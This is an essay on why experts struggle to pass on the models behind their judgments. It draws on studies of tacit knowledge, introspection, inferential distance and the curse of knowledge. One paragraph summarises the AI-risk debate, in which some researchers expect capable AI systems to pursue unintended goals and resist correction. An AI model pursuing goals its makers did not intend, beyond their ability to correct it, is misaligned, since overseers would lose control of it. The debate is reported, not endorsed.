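# Explaining the generators of one's beliefs: why experts struggle to pass on their underlying models

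## What it means to pass on the source of a belief

The generator of a belief is whatever produces it in the person who holds it, such as a model of the subject, practised skills, or remembered cases. A model here means a person's working picture of how something behaves, which they use, often without noticing, to predict and to judge. The same generator can produce new beliefs about new cases, so someone learning from an expert usually wants the generator and is disappointed to get only the beliefs. Experts in many fields can state what they think and offer some reasons for it without enabling anyone else to reach such conclusions alone.

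The word "generator" has no fixed technical meaning. In *Varieties Of Argumentative Experience* (2018), the essayist Scott Alexander used "high-level generators of disagreement" for whatever still divides two people once they understand each other's positions and agree on what the evidence shows. One of his examples is a person who has watched many well-meant regulations backfire and so distrusts the next one, even without being able to say how it would go wrong. Such an attitude typically draws on hundreds of cases. Alexander thought that the specific points the person raises in debate come from the attitude and are partly made up after the fact. If he is right, an opponent can refute every point without changing the attitude. The best remedy he could suggest was to share the situations that formed the generator. Alexander also counted moral commitments as generators, such as a refusal to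 let the state execute anyone. An expert's generator is narrower, since the beliefs it produces can turn out to be false.

### Conclusion, argument and model

Suppose a house buyer asks a surveyor about a crack in the bedroom wall, and the surveyor says it is harmless. That is a conclusion, and the buyer can use it only for this crack. When the buyer asks why, the surveyor explains that the plaster is new, that new plaster shrinks as it dries, and that the crack is no wider than a hair. This gives the buyer an argument to use again on the next patch of new plaster.

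At the second house, a stepped crack runs up the outside brickwork a few metres from a large willow. The argument about plaster doesn't help here. The surveyor immediately asks whether the house stands on clay, because tree roots draw water out of clay, clay shrinks as it dries, and the ground under that corner may be sinking. The surveyor is drawing on a model of how a house carries its weight and how the soil beneath it moves, along with memories of a few hundred walls. The remark about the plaster came from the same model, but the buyer heard only the part that applied to one crack and could not have guessed the rest.

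Part of what produces an expert's belief may never be put into words. Tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi made famous, is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. For example, a surveyor may feel uneasy about a wall well before they can say why.

People also hold conclusions whose generator is in someone else's head. Adam Zerner describes one of his own in *Models vs beliefs* (2025). Ben Taylor, who hosts a basketball podcast, ranked Draymond Green's peak as the 22nd best of the century. Zerner's own model puts Green somewhere in the 40s, 50s or even 60s, yet if forced to answer, he would say 22nd. That is sensible if Taylor knows more about basketball. But to rank a player Taylor had left out, Zerner would have to go back to the model he had just overruled.

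Two people can share a conclusion without sharing a model. In *A Sketch of Good Communication* (2018), Ben Pace gives the example of people comparing the year by which they think there is a 50% chance of human-level AI. Two of them may name similar years but recommend contradictory strategies because they reached their answers from different models.

### Could you regenerate it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and human reasoning, proposed a way to tell a model from a set of stored conclusions. He introduced it with a parable, *Artificial Addition* (2007), about people who add by instinct, much as real people see, without knowing how they do it. Their engineers therefore build calculators by typing in sums one at a time, for numbers from zero to a hundred. Such a machine returns thirteen for seven plus six, but an error for two hundred plus two hundred. Experts in that world argue over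 whether to enter more sums by hand or have the machine collect them from the Web, and nobody looks for the rule for addition.

A pupil who has only memorised sums is in the same position as the machine. The pupil needs 101 × 101 = 10,201 sums to cover every pair of numbers from 0 to 100, and still cannot add 101 and 1. A pupil who knows the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying can add whole numbers of any size. Both pupils give the same answers to the sums they have practised, so a teacher who sets only those sums cannot tell them apart. The difference appears when the numbers are new or when a pupil forgets a sum. The pupil who memorised it must go back to the teacher, while the pupil who can add works it out again.

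Yudkowsky turned this into a question for human learners the next day, in *Truly Part Of You* (2007): "How would I regenerate this knowledge if it were deleted from my mind?" He had found a similar idea in the work of the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that AI programmers gave the symbols in their programs suggestive English names and then mistook the names for understanding. McDermott advised them to use arbitrary labels instead. A program that records happiness as a state of mind looks less impressive when "state of mind" is replaced with "G1073". Yudkowsky compares this to a person who has learned from a physicist that light is waves. The person may expect nothing different to happen than if the physicist had said that light is made of little curvy things. In that case they have only memorized a sentence, and if they forget it, they will need a physicist to tell them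 again.

Yudkowsky made the test progressively stricter by imagining that he had lost more of his knowledge. He thought he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he lost every proof of it. If he lost the theorem too, he was less sure that he would notice there was anything to prove, but he thought he could calculate the third side of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 if told that it was calculable. He left open whether he could have reinvented the idea of mathematical proof.

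Most learners are somewhere in the middle of this scale. Many schoolchildren can carry a one without knowing why it works. They get every ordinary sum right, so they seem to have the generator. But when asked to add 2 hours 45 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes, they write 3 hours 75. A child who understands that carrying turns ten units into one larger unit can see that minutes must be carried at sixty, and gets 4 hours 15.

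Yudkowsky values adapting a method in this way as much as recovering a lost fact. He describes a shepherd who keeps count by dropping a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and taking one out for each that returns. An apprentice who has learned the routine as a kind of magic can follow it until an extra pebble falls in, but then has no idea what to do. The apprentice will also miss improvements that the shepherd might notice, such as adapting a nearby plant that drops a seed whenever a bird passes so that it counts sheep automatically.

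In the later essay *Gears in understanding* (2017), a LessWrong contributor who writes as Valentine proposes much the same test for any model: if you knew the model was accurate but forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out from the others? Valentine's first illustration is a set of gears in a box. Someone who can see how the gears mesh can work out which way the last one turns when the first one does, while someone looking at a closed box has to try it or ask. Valentine also suggests asking how incoherent it would be for the model to hold and the variable to be different. If the gears are visible, it would make no sense for the last one to turn the wrong way, but if the box is closed, either direction seems possible.

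Some knowledge fails the regeneration test through no fault of the learner. When LessWrong reposted Yudkowsky's essay in 2011 as *[SEQ RERUN] Truly Part of You*, a reader who posted as Logos01 pointed out that no model of reality would let anyone derive his given name. Another reader had made a similar complaint about foreign languages, since the Spanish word for "desk" can't be derived from anything else. The objection is correct and limits what the test can show. Every expert knows many such facts and can simply tell them to a listener. The test applies to the parts of knowledge where one piece constrains the next.

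A more serious difficulty is that people can't delete anything from their own minds. In a comment on the original essay, a father recalled that his daughter had once asked him how to solve a polynomial equation. Many years after his last algebra class, he started from scratch and arrived at the quadratic formula without seeing where he was heading. He admitted that he could not tell how much faint memories had guided him. People who run the test in their own heads have the same problem, and they also have every reason to judge themselves generously.

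Testing whether one person has passed a generator to another requires cases that the speaker never discussed. The transfer worked if the recipient reaches sound conclusions about those cases and could not have done so before. This is a stronger requirement than agreeing with the speaker. A buyer who absorbs a surveyor's mistaken theory of damp will agree with the surveyor in house after house, and both will be wrong. Their agreement is good evidence that the buyer learned the model, but the model is only worth having if it correctly explains the damp. Recipients may also disagree with the speaker for good reasons, because they have combined the new model with things the speaker does not know, so a teacher who treats every difference as a failure will sometimes mark down the best pupils.

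### From the expert's head to the listener's

Five things have to go right before the buyer can judge walls as the surveyor does. First, the surveyor needs some access to their own model. Experienced people often make a judgment without being aware of how they reached it, and the reasons they think of afterwards may not be the ones that led to it. Second, the surveyor needs a fairly accurate idea of what the buyer already knows, because people decide what to explain by guessing this. A surveyor who assumes everybody knows that clay shrinks will not think to mention it.

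The surveyor then has to convey the model in some form, and a sentence, a drawing and a morning spent looking at ten cracked houses differ greatly in how much of it they can carry. Whatever the form, the buyer has to build their own model from the message and their existing beliefs. A buyer who thinks of the ground as solid and unmoving may hear about the willow and conclude that its roots are pushing the wall over. That is the wrong mechanism, though it fits everything the surveyor said about trees, and it will make the buyer worry about the wrong trees at the next house. The last step is to check the buyer's model by showing them an unfamiliar wall and asking for their judgment before the surveyor gives one.

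People usually don't check what a listener has understood, which makes the other failures hard to tell apart. If a buyer remains unconvinced, they may have missed a basic idea that the surveyor never thought to mention, or they may have found a real flaw in the surveyor's case. Even a buyer who agrees may have memorized the conclusion without understanding the reasoning behind it.

### The dispute over AI risk

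The dispute over whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is one of the longest illustrations of the problem. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Some people expect disaster because it might be impossible to correct a system that is much more capable than its makers and pursues something they did not intend. In a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that humanity would have to get certain dangerous steps right on the first try, in conditions where one mistake kills everyone, and that it would fail. Ngo was uncertain across a broad range of possibilities and thought that the previous decade's evidence pointed towards an easier problem. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also takes the danger seriously, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he accused Yudkowsky of sliding from the claim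 that alignment must work on the first critical try to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a self-described alignment "insider" put the chance of doom at around 5%. These people have read one another's arguments, and time has not settled the dispute. Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* were still arguing over how far Christiano's forecasts had beaten Yudkowsky's. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on alignment, looked for the "main generators" of the disagreement in her *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that some of the ideas behind his view "defeat my abilities as an explainer".

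## What experts can report about their own thinking

Someone who says that about their own ideas has at least noticed that the explanation is incomplete. Experts often do not notice this. A surveyor gives what feels like a full account of examining a wall, but leaves out steps they no longer notice taking.

### What practice does to the steps

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report what they are attending to, and that attention holds only a handful of items at once. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head keeps track of several intermediate results, such as 315 for 7 times 45, and could report each one as it comes up. Someone who adds 3 and 4 has no intermediate steps to report because the answer comes straight from memory, though the same person probably counted on their fingers as a small child.

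With enough practice, a task like the multiplication becomes more like the addition. Ericsson and Simon compared this change to compiling a computer program, which means translating it in advance so that the machine doesn't have to interpret each line as it runs. The compiled program is typically about ten times faster, but its intermediate results can no longer be inspected. A trainee surveyor checks the width of a crack, then its direction, then the nearest tree, then the soil. Years later, the same surveyor looks up and sees that a corner is sinking. Such recognition may take a tenth of a second or less, and the person has no access to the stages in between. Similarly, chess grandmasters thinking about a position tend not to mention whatever led them directly to a move.

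An experiment that Ericsson and Simon reviewed may show a step dropping out of people's thinking with practice. In 1966, Dean and Martin had volunteers learn that A goes with B and B with C, and then that A goes with C. Under careful questioning, most said they had used at least one of the earlier items as a bridge. A group that kept practising for ten more trials after mastering the list reported bridges significantly less often. Ericsson and Simon thought these volunteers had stopped needing the bridge and now went directly from A to C, though the volunteers may just have forgotten using it. If Ericsson and Simon are right, a surveyor skilled enough to learn from is no longer aware of much that a beginner needs to hear.

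### Knowledge that was never in words

People also know things that they have never put into words, so lost steps can't be the whole explanation. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle allowed for such knowledge in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) by distinguishing knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He rejected the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then applying it. He pointed out that people can consult a rule well or badly, since they may choose the wrong rule or misjudge whether it fits. If every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule would require consulting another, and nobody could ever start.

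Ryle also described a pupil who accepts an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see why the conclusion follows. The teacher may add that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The pupil can accept that too and still not see why. Adding more sentences doesn't help, because the pupil lacks the ability to reason from the premises to the conclusion.

Some philosophers reject the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a certain way is a way to ride one. Even if they are right, a cyclist may be able to identify that way only by demonstrating it, so a teacher may still be unable to put it into words.

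Michael Polanyi claimed that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others but cannot say how. Polanyi also worked out a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it: to correct a given angle of lean, they steer along a curve whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of their speed, so at twice the speed they need a quarter of the curvature. Memorising this rule does not teach a beginner to ride.

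In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge by why it stays unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but don't, for example because they are keeping a secret or haven't realised that the listener lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance, depends on the body and nervous system. A scientist may write down the rule, but a human learner can't use it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Taber (2013), in a review of the book, reports that Collins compares individuals to parasites that feed on knowledge located in society. Riding a bicycle through city traffic takes such knowledge, because the rider has to know what drivers in that city expect of each other.

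The reason an expert leaves something unexplained affects how others can learn it. A surveyor could explain about clay in a minute if the buyer thought to ask. But learning to hear loose plaster by tapping it with the knuckles takes practice, and learning which cracks surveyors regard as ordinary takes time spent among them.

### Copying a laser

In 1970, Collins was wandering around the laboratories at the University of Essex looking for a master's thesis topic, and he wrote about a group that was trying to copy a new type of laser (Physics Today's *Q&A*, 2021). This was the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early that year. It is a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure, where an electrical discharge through the gas usually collapses into an arc.

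By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five in North America, and reported the results in *The TEA Set* (1974). He could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge to build the laser because a laser either works or doesn't.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Four of the twelve main transfers he mapped involved a person moving for a long period. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, he added that nobody succeeded when the informant was a "middle man" who had not built the laser himself.

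Sometimes the written instructions lacked a detail whose importance nobody had recognised. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone then considered insignificant. He could see this only because of his earlier experience. In another case the instructions were too demanding. The laboratory that developed one version of the laser handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

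The people who had built these lasers did not fully understand them either. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. He knew how to build the laser but had no coherent model of it to pass on, however candid he was.

The scientists also withheld information, though, which complicates the study as evidence about tacit knowledge. The early articles were mainly meant to establish priority. One scientist admitted that he told visitors the truth but "not the whole truth", and others answered questions without volunteering anything. Some of what the articles left out was therefore secret rather than tacit, and we can't tell from Collins's interviews how much. Collins also didn't claim that it was impossible to build a TEA laser from the literature. A later article even included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American group that set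 out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

In a later case, outsiders had difficulty telling whether scientists had a skill they couldn't convey or had made a mistake. Russian physicists said they had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, with a precision that other scientists thought impossible. According to Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), American and British laboratories could not reproduce the result, and the failure bred mistrust. Collins (2001) followed the episode through fieldwork among physicists, including observations at Glasgow University. Western scientists repeated the measurement about twenty years after the Russians made it, and Collins put at least some of the delay down to tacit knowledge.

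### Reasons that people make up

The laser builders knew more than they could put into words. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people also give explanations of their own thinking that go beyond what they can know about it.

In their best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings and say which was the best quality. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, many with a worried look that suggested they thought the interviewer was mad. Nisbett and Wilson hadn't planned to study position, and could only guess that people carried over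 a shopper's habit of holding off on the first things they see. But since the stockings were identical, their quality could not explain the preference for the right.

Psychologists use the word "confabulation" for a sincere but false account of the causes of one's own judgment. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who explain a judgment usually report what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than examining how they made it themselves. On this account, people explain their liking for a stocking by its knit rather than its place on a table because the knit is a more plausible reason.

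If so, a stranger should be able to guess people's explanations without knowing what went on in their heads. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women the file of an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant in four ways and then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the file, said how such details would influence them. The two sets of answers correlated strongly, between 0.77 and 0.99 depending on the rating.

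The women's reports about their intelligence ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders did at least as well, at 0.98. The women's correlations were only 0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility and −0.31 for how much they liked the applicant.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A detail that shifts a judgment also need not be its main cause, so people may have been right to name something else.

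None of these people were experts, but Nisbett and Wilson also discussed studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how heavily they weighed each piece of information. Researchers compared those statements with the weights that best fitted the professionals' actual judgments, and almost every study found at least some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the professionals were remembering what they had been taught to do. If so, a pupil who asks such an expert how they decide may hear textbook rules, including some that the expert no longer follows.

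### Better questions

Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these errors came from the questions. People can report a thought if they attended to it and are asked about it before the memory fades. In many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, participants had to theorise because the questions called for something other than such thoughts. Researchers asked some participants to sum up what they had done over many trials, or to say how they would have reacted to a story with a passage missing. They in effect asked others why they had behaved differently from people in another group, a comparison that no participant had made.

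They also complained that researchers had usually waited too long before questioning people. But Nisbett and Wilson had said that the questions often came within seconds. The complaint clearly doesn't apply to the stockings study, where the interviewer asked shoppers for their reasons as soon as they chose.

People can report their reasons accurately under better conditions. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people gave reasons that matched where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Ericsson and Simon also offered an explanation for some of the failures, including those in a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and within about 45 seconds they typically tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Fewer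 than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. One of the others, a psychology professor, credited a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who remembered reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. Those who did not mention it said that the idea had come all at once, as recognition does.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the stocking case concerns what caused the shoppers' decision, and so is weak evidence about whether they could observe themselves deciding. This may well succeed as a defense of introspection, but it doesn't help a learner much, because the learner wants to know what caused the expert's judgment in order to look for it in the next case.

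The two camps are close on that narrower point, since both accept that people asked about an influence they never attended to will infer an answer. The practical lesson from Ericsson and Simon is to have the surveyor think aloud while looking at a particular wall, rather than to ask how one judges walls in general. But asking better questions can't recover a step that the surveyor, through practice, no longer attends to. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

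### Counting what surgeons leave out

Researchers can count the steps that surgeons omit when teaching an operation by checking the lesson against a list made by a panel of surgeons. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps that drew on interviews with three other surgeons.

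| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. A student would therefore have heard about roughly half of the things to do, but very little about how to do them or choose between them. Figures for colonoscopy teaching are similar. Three surgeons described 50%, 30% and 26% of the "how-to" steps, and 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions.

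The exact percentages don't mean much, because there were only three teachers in each case and only five decisions on the cricothyrotomy list. They also depend on how finely the researchers divide up the operation. For the same procedure, *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) scored learners on a checklist of 17 steps. A surgeon may also leave a step out of a lesson because they don't take that step themselves.

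The usual explanation for the omissions is that years of repetition have made the knowledge automatic. Campbell and colleagues give it too, but they also remark that even expert surgeons don't perform a cricothyrotomy very often. Surgeons are therefore unlikely to have made every step automatic by repeating this operation, though they may bring automatic habits to it from others. When Sullivan and colleagues interviewed them afterwards, the three teachers described 44% of the steps unaided and 66% once prompted, with about a third never coming up. This suggests that they had left out some steps because nobody asked about them.

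### Silence and false accounts

An expert with a sound model may be unable to state it, or may unknowingly make one up instead, and the listener should respond differently in each case.

Suppose a surveyor condemns a wall and can say only that it looks wrong. The buyer knows they have only a verdict. If they press for reasons and get weak ones, they can refute them without learning much about the wall, for the same reason that Scott Alexander's debaters can lose every point and keep their attitude. The buyer might do better to look at more walls with the surveyor. Whether to believe the verdict in the meantime depends largely on whether the surveyor has had the chance to learn from past mistakes.

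Now suppose the surveyor is reacting to the stepped pattern of the crack and the willow nearby, but believes that the crack's width decided it. The buyer leaves with a gauge and a rule about width. They then reject a house over a wide but harmless crack in old plaster, and accept another with a hairline crack that steps up the brickwork beside a tree. The surveyor would have judged both correctly. The buyer had no reason to doubt the rule, and the surveyor can't correct it while still believing it. The surveyor's confidence doesn't help expose the error either, since Nisbett and Wilson expected people to feel most certain of an explanation when it was plausible and came easily to mind, whether or not it was true.

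One way to test how well people can state a rule they use is to have someone else apply the stated rule. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1970s experiment that did something close to this. Volunteers learned to sort items into a category, wrote down the rule they were using, and sorted a test series. A week later they sorted the series again from their own written descriptions, and people new to the experiment sorted it from the same descriptions. All the results were fairly similar, so the written rules captured most of what the volunteers had known. But the volunteers' second attempts were closer to the newcomers' attempts than to their own first ones, so they had originally known something that they didn't write down and had forgotten a week later.

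## Misjudging what the listener already knows

An expert who can state a correct rule and the real reasons for it may still assume the listener knows more than they do. A buyer who hears only that the willow has dried out the clay may picture hard, firm ground and wonder why the surveyor is worried.

### Inferential distance

Yudkowsky called this kind of gap "inferential distance", the number of ideas a listener must acquire before a claim and its reasons make sense. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), he argued that people habitually underestimate it. In the failed explanations he saw, the explainer had usually gone back one step, but the listener needed two or more.

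His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this argument strong because they know how important simplicity has been in the history of physics. To someone without that background, it sounds like a minor point in evolution's favour, and a biologist who treats it as decisive seems infatuated with their own ideas. The biologist concludes that the other person is an idiot. LessWrong's reference page *Inferential Distance* suggests that such a listener would first need to learn what counts as evidence and why some kinds are better than others, which is unlikely to happen in a short conversation.

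There is no agreed way of counting the ideas that make up the gap, despite the word "distance", and what one person treats as a single step another may treat as three. The listener may also lack practice rather than an idea. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 about people with no experience of using deep generalisations.

Yudkowsky argued that the habit comes from evolution, and that people still speak and listen as if they lived in the bands of their ancestors. He wrote that these bands had at most 200 members, who had no writing and shared all their background knowledge. Someone who discovered an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why they should drink water. Explanations hardly ever needed more than one new concept. In his account, anyone who made a claim without obvious support was a liar or a fool, so listeners had no reason to suspect that the speaker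 knew a subject they had never heard of.

He cited no evidence for this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Small societies without writing can have specialists, such as shamans who train for years, and it seems unlikely that everyone around them could follow their reasoning. The explanation is also hard to test, because people would make the same mistake if they used their own minds as a first guess about everyone else's. Nor is an ancestral band needed to explain why listeners are suspicious, since anyone today who believed every confident stranger with an unfamiliar theory would end up believing a lot of nonsense. People may well underestimate inferential distance even if this explanation of why they do so is wrong.

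### A chain of ten steps

Suppose an argument has ten steps, and the listener needs all of them and has a 90% chance of understanding each one. The chance of following the whole argument is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty steps, it is about 12%. The 90% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how an explanation can get most steps across and still usually fail.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, but in a real audience someone who has followed the first nine is more likely than others to follow the tenth. Suppose half the listeners know the field and understand each step with a probability of 0.99, while the other half manage only 0.81. The average for each step is still 0.9, but about 90% of the first group and 12% of the second will reach the end, which is 51% of the whole audience. In the most extreme case, one listener in ten understands nothing, the rest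 understand everything, and 90% reach the end. The 35% figure is therefore probably too low for a mixed audience as a whole, and much too high for the listeners who most need the explanation.

Checking each step makes a large difference. Suppose the explainer always finds out whether the listener has understood, explains once more if not, and has the same 0.9 chance of success the second time. The listener then understands each step with a probability of 0.99, and the whole argument about 90% of the time. This takes only about one extra explanation on average. If the checks catch only half of the misunderstandings, the chance of understanding the whole argument is about 57%. If the explainer only asks "does that make sense?" and the listener always says yes, the chance stays at 35%.

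### Guessing what other people know

Informed people tend to overestimate what uninformed people know or will understand, a tendency known as the curse of knowledge. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber tested it in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. Other students read the same reports with the true 1980 figure included and had to guess the first group's average prediction.

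The informed students should have ignored the true figure, since the first group hadn't seen it. Camerer and colleagues described how far they failed to do so with a single number, *w*:

guess = *w* × true earnings + (1 − *w*) × first group's average prediction

If the first group predicted $3 on average and the company earned $4, an informed student who guesses $3 has a *w* of 0 and shows no curse of knowledge. A student who guesses $4 has a *w* of 1 and treats the result as something everyone could have foreseen. A guess of $3.50 gives a *w* of 0.5. The informed students' average guesses were somewhat biased towards the true figure, while students who hadn't seen it could guess the first group's predictions without bias.

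One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 earnings by about 30 cents, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. Camerer and colleagues point out that a reader who knows the 1980 figure will notice this remark because it explains the rise, and may assume that everybody else used it too. To the first group, who didn't know the 1980 figure, it was one detail among many. A willow near a cracked wall probably stands out to a surveyor in the same way.

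More recent experiments suggest that as people go over material repeatedly, they also get worse at judging which parts are difficult for others. In Tullis and Feder (2022), *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated how many people would know each one without having studied it. They then went through the same questions twice more. A separate group of 100 students had already shown how hard the questions were. According to the fitted trend, participants' overestimates of other people's knowledge rose from about 9 percentage points in the first round to 12 in the third. The correlation between their estimates and the questions' real difficulty fell from about 0.54 to 0.49.

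These changes are small, but the loss of judgment about difficulty may be the more serious one for a teacher. An expert who overestimated everyone's knowledge by the same amount could correct for it by explaining everything a little more, but one who can't tell the hard points from the easy ones doesn't know where to explain more.

Knowing the answer also helped in one way, though. In another of Tullis and Feder's experiments, participants estimated other people's knowledge without first having to answer the questions, and repetition no longer made their estimates less accurate. Those who could see the correct answers overestimated other people's knowledge by about 6 percentage points more than those who couldn't, but they were better at telling which questions were hard.

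At least one well-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge has failed a replication attempt. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, reported that adults who know how an event turned out are worse at reasoning about what somebody else believes about it. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists only one attempt to repeat the study, a failed one from a 2023 collection of student projects. One student project is weak evidence, and following a character's false belief is a different task from estimating what a novice knows. But the failure is a reason not to assume that the curse appears whenever one person knows more than another.

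### Guessing whether the message got through

Elizabeth Newton ran the most famous experiment on this subject for her unpublished 1990 Stanford dissertation. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a partner tried to name it. The tappers predicted that their partners would name half of the songs correctly, but the partners named only 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. Writers mostly cite these figures secondhand, and their accounts differ on the details. In JesseGalef's *Overcoming the Curse of Knowledge* (2011), the tappers choose from 25 songs, while in Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* they think of one themselves.

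Chip and Dan Heath, whose book *Made to Stick* popularised the study, attribute the tappers' overconfidence to knowing the song's title. A reader who commented on JesseGalef's post suggested, more convincingly, that tappers hear the tune in their heads as they tap, so they would probably expect too much of their partners even if they had forgotten the title. Another reader claimed that his family scored nearly 100% at this game because they always tapped "Jingle Bells". Experts who talk mainly to each other may similarly overestimate how much their words convey, because their listeners already know most of what they mean.

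Tapping exaggerates the problem because it conveys so little of a song. In 2002, Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly found a smaller error with ordinary speech. They gave speakers ambiguous sentences, such as one about a man chasing a woman on a bicycle, and asked them to say each one so that a listener would understand a particular meaning. Speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but listeners understood the intended meaning only 61% of the time. Speakers believed they had been understood in 46% of the cases where the listener had misunderstood. Psychologists use the term "illusion of transparency" for people's tendency to overestimate how clearly others can see what they mean.

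Experts also misjudge how long it takes to learn something. Hinds (1999), in *The curse of expertise*, asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long beginners would take to complete a task. The training company OpenSesame describes the task as learning to do things like save and erase a voicemail on a mobile phone. The experts underestimated the time and were less accurate than the intermediate users. Someone who learned a subject last year may therefore be a better guide to what beginners find hard than their teacher.

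### Why nobody notices

Listeners could correct these mistakes by saying when they are lost, but they often just nod. A nod may mean that they agree, are being polite, or want the speaker to continue. In *Listeners as Co-Narrators* (2000), a study of face-to-face storytelling, researchers distracted some of the listeners. These listeners responded less, and in particular made fewer responses specific to the story. The narrators then told their stories less well, especially at what should have been a dramatic ending. The study wasn't about explanation, but it suggests that speakers rely on specific responses more than they realise. For example, a surveyor learns more about what a buyer has understood from the question "so would a smaller tree be all right?" than from nods.

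Listeners who don't know they have missed something can't report it. This often happens when a technical term is also an everyday word. Geologist Callan Bentley's list of such terms, which JesseGalef passes on, includes "positive", "bias", "error" and "values". A climate scientist who says warming has a positive feedback means that it causes further warming, but many people will think "positive" means good. They know all the words and the sentence makes sense to them, so they have no reason to ask a question. The buyer who imagines dry clay as firm ground has no reason to ask either, whereas an unfamiliar word like "subsidence" would at least have prompted a question.

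Speakers who do suspect a gap may find it awkward to mention. Yudkowsky warned that a speaker who hints at being a dozen steps ahead of the audience will seem condescending. Camerer and colleagues noted that the curse of knowledge also makes the problem seem less urgent, because experts who think others already share their knowledge see less need to pass it on.

### Which corrections work

Telling people about the curse doesn't seem to help. Tullis and Feder cite a 1996 study in which explicit warnings failed to reduce it, and a 2020 study in which instructing people to concentrate on the other person's perspective also failed. Hinds tried to correct the experts' underestimates, partly by alerting them to surprises that might come up during the task, but the experts resisted these efforts.

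Money hasn't removed the bias either. Camerer and colleagues paid a dollar for each guess that was within 10% of the right answer. The bias persisted despite this small incentive, but they offered it to everyone who made these guesses, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced the bias. Rewards and penalties made no difference in a 1995 study of accounting decisions that Tullis and Feder cite.

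Camerer and colleagues also told 13 participants the right answer after every guess, and they did no better overall than 19 who received no feedback. The groups were small, but the result makes sense because learning how badly you misjudged what people expected of one company doesn't tell you much about what they expected of the next.

A market did reduce the bias. Two groups of nine students traded assets whose value depended on an earlier group's predictions, and they showed about half as much bias as people who guessed alone. The less biased traders seemed to know they were less biased, and they made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers. A surveyor talking to a single buyer has no competitors to correct the price.

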